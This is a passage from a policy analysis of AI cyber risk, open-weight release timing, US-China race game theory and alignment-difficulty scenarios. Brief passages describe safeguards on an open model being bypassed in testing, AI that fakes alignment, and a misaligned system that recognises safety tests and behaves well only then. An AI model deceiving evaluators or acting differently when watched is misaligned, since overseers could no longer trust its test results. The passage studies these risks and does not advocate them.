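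Balassone and colleagues read this as near-parity, but 46 agents are too few to establish that. Under the strictest definition, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a 4-percentage-point advantage for defenders to about a 30-point advantage for attackers. The setup helped defenders, who had full control of their own computers from the start, while attackers began with only an address. The 15-minute limit may also have been too short for attacks with several stages. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The lead authors' company makes the software that ran the agents.

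The model is also more than a year old, and both sides have improved since. The answer probably still depends on what counts as defense. For example, a hospital can stop an intruder by shutting down its own patient records, but this achieves little as defense because the staff can't use the records either.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real incidents avoid the artificial conditions of a contest but are harder to interpret. In mid-September, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported plenty of evidence that attackers were using AI but no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws. Sanabria suspected that attackers didn't need new flaws, because so many computers still had old, unfixed ones.

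A few weeks later, researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and reports of successful attacks increased. Shortly before the disclosures, Lambert (2026) had written in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered comparably capable, had been public for over a month without much visible effect. By the end of October, he still largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it, and that "fine" understated the turbulence for anyone who had not expected any.

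In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold.

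The Japanese figure comes closest to measuring harm, but it can't isolate the effect of AI. A single flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of reports at once, and no one knows how many breaches would have happened without AI. Incident reports also include only attackers' successes, and Firefox's list of fixes includes only defenders', so neither shows how many attacks failed because someone had already installed a patch.

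Still, the incidents are evidence against the view that AI makes no practical difference to attackers, and they are consistent with the British centre's emphasis on ordinary security practice. They don't show that defenders' position will keep getting worse, because the flaw model also predicts a burst of attacks followed by a burst of repairs when both sides suddenly get better tools.

### Giving defenders a head start

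Anthropic chose the second of the three options for Mythos Preview, giving the model to selected organizations in April 2026 under a program called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3, an open model with similarly strong abilities, became available to everyone.

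Z.ai also gave defenders a head start, but a much shorter one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held the weights back for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. Two weeks is less than the median wait for a Firefox fix in the spring. The safeguards also added little protection. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got around them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but *a year to fix security* points out this financial interest and still agrees with them.

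A head start helps as long as defenders are still repairing systems. Suppose they can repair 60 percent of important systems within one month, 80 percent within three, 90 percent within six and 95 percent within a year. If an equally capable open model arrives after three months, a fifth of the systems are still exposed. Three more months would halve that share, but halving it again would take another six. These percentages are invented, but diminishing returns are likely in practice, because the quickest owners update first and the remaining systems belong to slower ones.

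Withholding the model from everyone would also waste the months before an open equivalent arrives. Unless secrecy slowed competitors, that equivalent would arrive just as soon, and defenders would have repaired nothing in the meantime. For cybersecurity, withholding the model therefore makes sense only if nobody else is close to building one like it or if all developers agree to hold back.

### How long the head start lasts

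Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Barry that Epoch AI published in October 2026, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for two earlier open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

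The range in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each require one skill, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In long simulated attacks on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated attacks are closer to real ones, but AISI has fewer of them, and the networks have no active defenders.

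For general ability, the lag is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Its developer had released the weights on November 4, 64 days after the first closed model reached that score, and the other 29 days passed after the release. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for a defender who wants to know how long a new ability takes to reach open-weight models.

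Other choices lengthen the estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models to public tests. Raschka's method also measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, so defenders who get private access before release, as in Project Glasswing, have more time than it estimates.

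If these estimates are right, defenders have enough time to patch a browser but not much else. Firefox updates automatically, so two months is ample time to fix a known flaw and deliver the fix. Companies typically take weeks or months to fix flaws in their own systems, and they first have to learn that the flaws exist. Even Barry's estimate of six to seven months would be too short for equipment that is updated once a year. Defenders who are slow to install fixes therefore gain more from faster maintenance, or from taking vulnerable equipment off the internet, than from early access to the best model.

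### What an open release adds

Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights should count only its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do with tools they would have anyway. For example, if a model would cause ten extra serious incidents a month, and a competitor will publish an equally capable one in six months regardless, publishing now would add 60 incidents. If open access also helps small organizations prevent four incidents a month, the net addition is 36. If the competitor is only two months away, the net addition falls to 12.

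A short lag thus weakens the case against any single release, but also gives defenders less time to prepare. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made an argument of this kind in June, when open models had nearly caught up and cybersecurity agencies from five English-speaking countries were warning organizations to get ready. The argument came somewhat early. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, then probably the best open model for hacking, was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap in August, so the restriction on Mythos Preview had given defenders a few more months.

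Marginal risk also looks different for one developer than for all of them together. Each can truthfully say that a rival will soon publish something similar, but if they all publish for that reason, the lag stays short. A country that restricts only its own developers has the same problem. On December 3, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost three months further than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American ban on open releases would not have given defenders any more time.

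There are good reasons to want open models. AISI notes that organizations can run them without sending data to the developer and adapt them to their own tasks. No company can change or withdraw them once they are in use, and some safety research requires access to the weights. In AISI's tests, open models were also cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it matched. A small software team that wants to check its own code benefits from the same price difference.

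Vetting can also leave defenders without access. A program for selected partners will reach the makers of operating systems but probably not a town's water utility or the volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that thousands of companies use. In the flaw model, these defenders have a low d while attackers with stolen access have a high a. This is why Lambert sees open models as a source of balance. The British reports of resold access to closed models show that keeping weights private doesn't keep every attacker out.

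The strongest consideration on the other side is that a developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later, but one that wrongly publishes it can't take it back, even if, as AISI warns, users remove its safeguards. This favors delaying open release whenever defenders can use the time, and the delay should be long enough for them to install fixes. It doesn't justify withholding a model indefinitely once comparable ones are public.

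### Why biology is different

The same open models are also catching up in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports, citing the nonprofit SaferAI, that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and hacking tasks. It refused none of the biology test tasks that could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. If the lag is about the same in both fields, they differ mainly in how long defenders need.

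A software maker can write a patch in days and send it to hundreds of millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to go through trials, and factories then have to produce every dose. Even with the COVID vaccines, a head start of four to seven months would have ended before anyone outside the trials received a dose. Defenders also can't search the human body for flaws and remove them in advance, so they can do much less with early access to a model.

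Some features of biology favor the defender. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which can be downloaded. If most people take a vaccine, it can also slow a disease enough to protect some of those who don't. The risk that AI adds depends on how much it helps people who lack the practical skill. Researchers measure this with uplift studies, which compare people using AI with people using only ordinary sources such as the internet. These studies have tended to find that AI helps more with written tasks than with hands-on laboratory work. Their results become outdated quickly because developers have usually released better models by the time a study is published.

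A small amount of help to attackers could matter more in biology than a large amount in cybersecurity, because a successful biological attack could kill many people before a countermeasure exists. Defenders would need a head start of years to prepare, for example by improving disease surveillance, stockpiling protective equipment and building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Restricting a model to vetted users can't provide that much time by itself, because open models are only months behind. A developer that wants to publish a model for its benefits to software security therefore has to limit the model's dangerous biological abilities before release, in a way that users can't easily reverse.

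## Whether states should race, cooperate or deter each other

An American ban on open-weight releases would do little good while Chinese developers keep publishing comparable models. Similarly, but with far more at stake, a government that holds back alone on superintelligence may give its rival the lead. Racing, however, may cause a catastrophe for both. Whether a government should race, seek an agreement or threaten its rival's project depends on how dangerous racing is, how long a lead would last, and how well each side can see what the other is doing.

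### A game for two states

Suppose two equally capable states each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. The payoffs are invented, like those for Proceed and Delay. If both hold back, each gets 70. If one or both race, catastrophe follows with probability s and leaves both with nothing. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer gets 100 and its rival 20, while two racers get 60 each. The table gives one state's average payoff.

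| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 70 | 20(1 − s) |
| Race | 100(1 − s) | 60(1 − s) |

If the rival races, racing is always the better reply. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 100(1 − s) is more than 70, that is, when s is below 0.3.

If the risk is below 30 percent, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so a treaty needs enforcement. At a 10 percent risk, a state that races alone gets 90 instead of the 70 it would get by holding back, so only an expected penalty of more than 20 would deter it.

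Above 0.3, neither state wants to race if it is sure the other won't. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Both can still end up racing, because neither wants to be the only one holding back, but credible reassurance may be enough to prevent this. The table shows how confident a state has to be in its rival's restraint before holding back becomes the better choice.

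| Risk of catastrophe from one racer | Confidence needed | Confidence needed if a second racer adds an equal, independent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no level is enough | no level is enough |
| 40% | 71% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 80% | 14% | none |

Extra risk from a second racer doesn't change the switching point of 0.3, which applies to a lone racer. But it makes a mutual race less attractive, so a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back before it holds back too. Once the risk from one racer exceeds two-thirds, a state does better to hold back even if its rival races.

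If competition makes both sides much more reckless, the situation can also become a game of chicken. Suppose one racer creates a 20 percent risk and two create a 75 percent risk. Racing then has an expected value of 80 instead of 70 if the rival holds back, but 15 instead of 16 if the rival races. Each state would try to convince the other that it will race no matter what.

### The size of the prize

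The switching point equals the gain from winning alone divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe, both measured relative to mutual restraint. In this game, it is 30/(30 + 70), or 30 percent. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the same rule and gives the example of someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, which puts the switching point at a 10 percent risk.

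The loser's payoff of 20 does not appear in the rule, so fear of losing gives a state no reason to race against a rival that is certain to hold back. It does raise how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before holding back itself. Personal interests may matter more. One commenter on the post noted that superintelligence could save a leader from dying of old age. A leader who considered that benefit as large as the danger would want to race alone at any risk below 50 percent.

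The prize also depends on how long a lead lasts. If the rival soon catches up, so that a lone racer gets 80 and its rival 40, the switching point falls to 12.5 percent. If the lone racer gets 70 or less, racing alone isn't worthwhile at any risk. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones. Beliefs about how long leads last affect what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis exercise in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response.

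Reassurance works only if both governments put the risk above the switching point. If one puts it at 40 percent and the other at 10, the second will race, and the first, expecting this, will race too.

### How much speed recklessness buys

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, build a similar model at RAND. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their model AGI always arrives, and each state chooses only between a baseline pace and a faster one with less safety work. The first state to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk. A state that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival still comes first with probability x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

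(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.1, the left side is 32. If x rises to 0.4, so that the careful state still has a 40 percent chance of coming first, the left side falls to 8. The model's result therefore depends on how much speed a state gains by neglecting safety, which gets less attention than the size of the prize. Abraham and colleagues estimate none of these values, so despite the paper's title, they show when a prisoner's dilemma would exist, not that one does. They also assume that both states see the same risks and rewards.

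In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and the states earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Suppose the left side is 32, c is 20, and each state commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, restraint is stable when a state earns at least 1.3 units more per round by keeping to the baseline than by accelerating alone. At 50 percent, the difference must be at least 12 units. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems far away.

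### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

People who want an American crash program to build superintelligence often assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own country's democracy.

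If the chances were 10 percent for war, 15 percent for loss of control and 10 percent for the end of democracy, the chance of at least one would be 31 percent, just above the switching point in the game. An undemocratic government might count only the first two, a combined risk of 23.5 percent, and still prefer to race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma as long as the chance of such disasters is "non-negligible", but that condition is too weak. A 10 percent risk is hardly negligible, yet a lone racer in the game would still get 90 instead of 70, so racing would still be the better choice. Nor can we identify a trust dilemma from the fact that both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, because they have the same preference in a prisoner's dilemma.

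In the paper's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent, the United States should hold back instead.

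The proposal thus depends on how visible a rival's project is. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centers. They acknowledge that this could change if developers spread training over many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduce the computation needed. Algorithms have been improving quickly, so inspectors may be able to identify projects by data center size for only a few years.

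### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that states will voluntarily hold back AI development, because armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid. They expect states to disable any rival project that threatens to produce a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

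A state would begin with espionage and then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could launch overt cyberattacks on cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Protecting a project is hard because an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, and insiders could still sabotage it. They think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already exists by default but needs upkeep, including a shared understanding of each step of escalation and agreements not to fortify data centers.

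The threat works only if sabotage is likely to succeed. Suppose the risk of catastrophe in the game is 10 percent and successful sabotage leaves the racer with a payoff of 50. Racing against a restrained rival is then a bad choice only if the rival would stop the project more than half the time.

The rival must also be willing to attack. Suppose an attack has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, which would restore the rival's payoff to 70. If the attack fails, the payoff is 18, and if it leads to war, the payoff is zero. If the rival could join the race instead, for a payoff of 54, it should attack only if the chance of war is below about 9 percent. If it is too far behind to catch up, it would get only 18 by not attacking, so it should accept a chance of war of up to 70 percent. The threat of attack is therefore least credible early in a project and most dangerous near the end.

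Mazarr argues in his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, so each side would watch the other in constant fear of missing it. He adds that nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after being attacked, whereas MAIM relies on threats to strike first.

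In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Leaders may even dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think states might risk war if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at explosive speed.

Better defenses could also defeat MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states will be able to deter each other only by threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Progress in cyberdefense that protects hospitals and power grids could therefore weaken deterrence between states. MAIM could also fail if takeoff is very fast, because spies might not notice the danger in time.

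Sabotage may become routine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American–Chinese race as a single-round prisoner's dilemma. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two states sabotage each other instead.

### What rivals should know about each other

Deterrence and treaties both require information about the other side. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that more information can make a race more dangerous.

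In their model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the level of safety the team chose. Suppose there are two teams, capability ranges from 0 to 2, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. Giving up one percentage point of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add a point of risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

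If each team knows only its own capability, the risk rises to one-third. A weak team would probably lose if it were careful, so it gives up little by taking risks. When both teams are weak, both take risks, and one of them wins.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the risk is five-twelfths, or about 42 percent. The stronger team always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, because at any higher level its rival would gain by cutting safety and overtaking it. A close race is therefore dangerous when both sides know it is close.

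The ranking can reverse when the teams are less hostile and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, making public information safer than private information. The model also leaves out agreements not to build and teams so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Information about who is ahead causes the trouble here, but enforcing a treaty requires knowing whether a state is secretly racing. Suppose inspectors have some chance of discovering a secret project early enough for the other state to join the race on equal terms. If they do, the cheater gets 60(1 − s) instead of 100(1 − s). At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a 31 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive. At a 10 percent risk, the chance has to be 56 percent. Imperfect inspections can therefore sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the other state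 responds in time.

Inspectors should ideally confirm compliance without revealing how capable either side is. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that examine code on site and report only whether a facility is building a forbidden model, though they call the idea speculative. Such inspectors would also ease an older problem that Katzke and Futerman take from arms control research: inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets.

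The most ambitious treaty proposal depends heavily on such inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the size of training runs and ban research that advances toward superintelligence, but people would keep access to today's safe applications.

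The research ban addresses the problem that better algorithms would gradually make any fixed limit on hardware ineffective. But a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to find than a data center. The agreement would fail if secret research went undetected, or if a government considered the danger too small to justify the sacrifice.

### Riding out a rival's lead

A state could also prepare to survive a rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, describes a way to do this without trying to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

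The most important parameter here is how much harm a rival's lead can do. If resilience raises the loser's payoff in the game from 20 to 50, a state facing a 40 percent risk of catastrophe needs to be only 38 percent sure that its rival will show restraint, rather than 71 percent. If resilience also cuts the lone winner's payoff from 100 to 85, because a prepared opponent is harder to dominate, the switching point falls from 30 to 18 percent.

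Mazarr proposes a similar strategy and adds formal promises between states not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment gives one side absolute dominance. A sudden breakthrough that no defense could withstand would defeat both strategies. Resilience against a rival's weapons also does little to reduce the risk that someone loses control of a superintelligence. A state that considers this the main danger still needs an agreement to slow down.

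These strategies are hard to combine, and a government that pursued all three at once could lose the benefits of each. MAIM requires data centers to remain vulnerable, while Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and harden parts of the AI industry. Concealment would also hinder treaty inspectors.

### The American lead and the prospects for a deal

The United States still has a small lead over China. In the comparisons above, China's best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the best closed models, depending on the task. The comparisons exclude unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

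A clear lead can make one side more willing to pause and the other less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that can each pause to maximize safety or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. One of them eventually wins even if both pause. In a winner-takes-all contest between equal states that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a state to pause even while its rival races, losing control has to be at least 8.9 times as bad.

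Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning on equal terms. By the same formulas, it should pause, whatever its rival does, once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The state behind should join the pause only once that ratio reaches 3.6. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it. If the loser could count on 30 percent of the winner's benefits, the threshold for the state behind would fall to 2.2. An American offer to pause would therefore be more persuasive if it included a credible promise to share the gains.

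Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger, which would make a pause more attractive to them. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, safety summits and new safety institutes. Most of this evidence concerns Western countries, and founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead.

The evidence on whether the United States and China will race or cooperate is mixed. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. In September 2026, President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States would stay ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues judged in October that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use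 matters as much as having the best model. President Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

A government's speeches are weak evidence of its intentions, because a government that plans to race has good reason to sound cautious. Agreeing to inspections of its largest data centers would be stronger evidence, because a state has much more to lose from inspections if it plans to cheat.

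## Tables that match strategies to scenarios

A government has to choose an overall AI strategy while several parameters are unknown. It can organize the problem with a scenario matrix, a table whose axes are uncertain parameters and whose cells are possible futures, each matched to the strategy that suits it best. For the payoff table introduced at the start, the matrix would have only two cells, with Proceed as the strategy if alignment is easy and Delay if it is hard.

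In late 2024, a group of AI governance analysts published a larger matrix online. Its axes are alignment difficulty and the time left until transformative AI, which they define as AI that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. They compare three strategies that they think underlie most advocacy in the field.

Under *cooperative development*, many companies and countries keep building AI, subject to regulation. The more responsible developers use their lead to spread defenses, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, before dangerous AI becomes common. Under *strategic advantage*, the United States or a small group of allies takes control of the leading laboratories and tries to build aligned AI before anyone else. Under a *global moratorium*, states jointly halt development above a set capability level until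 safety research catches up. One proposed moratorium would last 20 years.

### Which strategy for which future

The analysts published their matrix as a colored map with gradual transitions. The table simplifies it.

| | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderately hard | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
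| Very hard or impossible | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

Cooperative development is the analysts' default because it concentrates power the least. If there are decades left, ordinary regulation has time to work, and researchers may find a new approach to alignment even if all the current ones fail.

If alignment is easy but little time is left, the main danger is misuse. Terrorists or hostile states could get powerful AI before anyone has built defenses against it, and a single government project might prevent this. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who builds the AI, because nobody could control it. The analysts call a race under these conditions a "suicide race".

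The middle row involves the most guesswork. In this scenario, an AI may pretend to be aligned, and a regulator would struggle to detect this. A central project can put as much work into alignment as it wants without proving anything to a regulator, so the analysts think strategic advantage could remain the better choice even with more than five years left. If only about three years are left, they lean toward a moratorium even when alignment is easy, because society could not adapt to misuse in time.

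### Changing strategy later

A government whose strategy turns out not to fit its scenario may want to switch. The analysts think it could move from cooperative development to a moratorium by gradually tightening its rules, or to strategic advantage by taking over the laboratories. Switching away from strategic advantage is much harder, because rivals will have started racing too and will not trust an offer to stop. A government could move from a moratorium to cooperative development, though faster chips might by then allow a sudden leap in AI. The analysts consider a switch from a moratorium to strategic advantage infeasible.

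They conclude that a government unsure which cell of the table it is in should probably start with cooperative development. This is good advice only if the government would notice a mistake in time to act. The option of pursuing strategic advantage also disappears gradually. If a rival uses the cooperative years to catch up, there may be no advantage left to exploit.

### Advice for someone who does not know the cell

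One reader of the matrix objected that cooperative development makes sense only for someone extremely confident that alignment is easy, because misalignment would do far more harm than an unnecessary moratorium. One of the analysts replied that the advice in each cell is meant for someone who already knows which future is coming. He agreed that weighting all the cells by probability would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium.

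Under the payoff table, Delay is the better choice for an adviser who puts the probability of hard alignment at 0.4, with an expected payoff of 62 against 60 for Proceed. But this adviser considers the easy future more likely, and the entry for that future is Proceed. Following the entry for the likelier future gives the wrong answer whenever the probability of hard alignment is between 0.375 and 0.5.

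A matrix that lists only the best strategy for each future also leaves out good compromises. Suppose a shorter delay would yield 85 if alignment is easy and 40 if it is hard. The matrix would omit it, because Proceed does better if alignment is easy and Delay does better if it is hard. But if the probability of hard alignment is 40 percent, the shorter delay has an expected value of 67, higher than either Proceed or Delay. It is the best of the three options whenever that probability is between 27 and 60 percent.

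The analysts rank the strategies by judgment without stating payoffs, so readers can't do this calculation for the larger matrix. Two people could fill in identical matrices and still disagree about what to do. For example, the switching point doubles if Delay's payoff in the hard world falls to 10, but Delay is still the best entry for that cell.

### Assumptions behind the cells

The matrix is meant for someone who has no preference among the three strategies before considering the two axes. The analysts admit that this is unrealistic. In their view, someone who expects a national AI race to end in war should keep that objection but rate strategic advantage somewhat higher where alignment is easy and time is short. The cells therefore show which way each parameter should shift a person's opinion, though a strong enough objection can outweigh any of them.

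The analysts also treat all three strategies as achievable, although they consider a moratorium the least likely to be adopted. They warn that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome, because it would slow careful developers and let reckless ones take the lead. If a moratorium that holds is worth 80, one that fails 20, and cooperative development 50, governments should attempt a moratorium only when it is more likely than not to hold. The risk of failure is a particular problem in the left-hand column, where the case for a moratorium is strongest but diplomats have the least time to negotiate one.

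The parameters are also correlated. The analysts expect short timelines to coincide with a fast takeoff and an advantage for attackers, since defenses take time to spread through society. They expect hard alignment to favor attackers too, because it makes reliable defensive AI harder to build. These correlations let them combine four parameters into two axes, but a future that doesn't fit the pattern has no cell of its own. For example, transformative AI could arrive within two years and then improve slowly because computing power is scarce. The matrix puts that future in the same column as an intelligence explosion, although regulators would have far more time to respond.

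Finally, a strategy can change which column of the table applies. A moratorium lengthens the time left, while a national race shortens it, so a government that has eight years may have only four if it starts a race.

People disagree about which column of the table applies, as well as which row. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will make human researchers unnecessary in 2027, which corresponds to the far left of the table, where the analysts lean toward a moratorium even if alignment is easy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, which corresponds to a column much further right, where the analysts favor cooperative development even if alignment is hard. Between these extremes, the choice of strategy depends mostly on alignment difficulty, which is the harder of the two axes to estimate.

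### Ten levels of difficulty

The rows of the matrix come from Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), which ranks possible worlds by the methods that would be enough to align transformative AI.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the AI bad goals |
| 2 | Training on human feedback about its behavior |
| 3 | Adding feedback from another AI to cover unusual cases |
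| 4 | Using AI to help people supervise work they could not check alone |
| 5 | Having AI help invent better methods of supervision |
| 6 | Inspecting the AI's internal workings as part of supervision |
| 7 | Experimenting on dangerous but contained systems |
| 8 | Understanding in advance how AI generalizes from its training |
| 9 | Replacing deep learning, the basis of today's AI |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

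Levels 1 to 3 count as easy, 4 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as very hard. Up to level 3, developers can rely on how a system behaves. From level 4 on, a system capable enough to earn perfect marks from human evaluators has probably learned to show them what they want to see. From level 8 on, new abilities emerge so suddenly that earlier methods stop working, and experiments are no longer safe. The matrix is inconsistent about level 4, which is classed as moderate in one passage and as easy in another, though it is the first level at which developers can't rely on good behavior alone.

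The same research can be useful at one level and harmful at another. If the world is at level 2, better training on human feedback solves the problem. At level 6, it makes AI more capable and easier to sell while hiding the misalignment. Martin thinks this explains a common attitude among researchers: "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities."

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the main concerns are misuse and economic disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a major scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's task would be to gather evidence of this and persuade the world to stop developing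 such systems.

Anthropic chose a portfolio of research meant to be useful in all three scenarios. A critic replied that the actions that suit different scenarios can conflict even if the research topics do not. For example, building ever more capable models to study them is reasonable in the optimistic scenario but very risky in the pessimistic one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks highly of Anthropic if the safety problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If they are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, describes the company's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to do alignment research. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, partly because the lead may last less than a month, but concedes that it might be the best one available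 if the risk of misalignment is negligible.

### Why passing a test proves little

Anthropic warned in 2023 that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. The problem is partly one of probability. Suppose someone gives a system a 50 percent chance of being aligned. An aligned system passes a certain safety test 95 percent of the time. A misaligned system that often recognizes tests, and behaves well when it does, passes 80 percent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system is aligned is

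(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54.

A pass raises confidence only from 50 to 54 percent, because it was likely either way. A failure would lower confidence to 20 percent.

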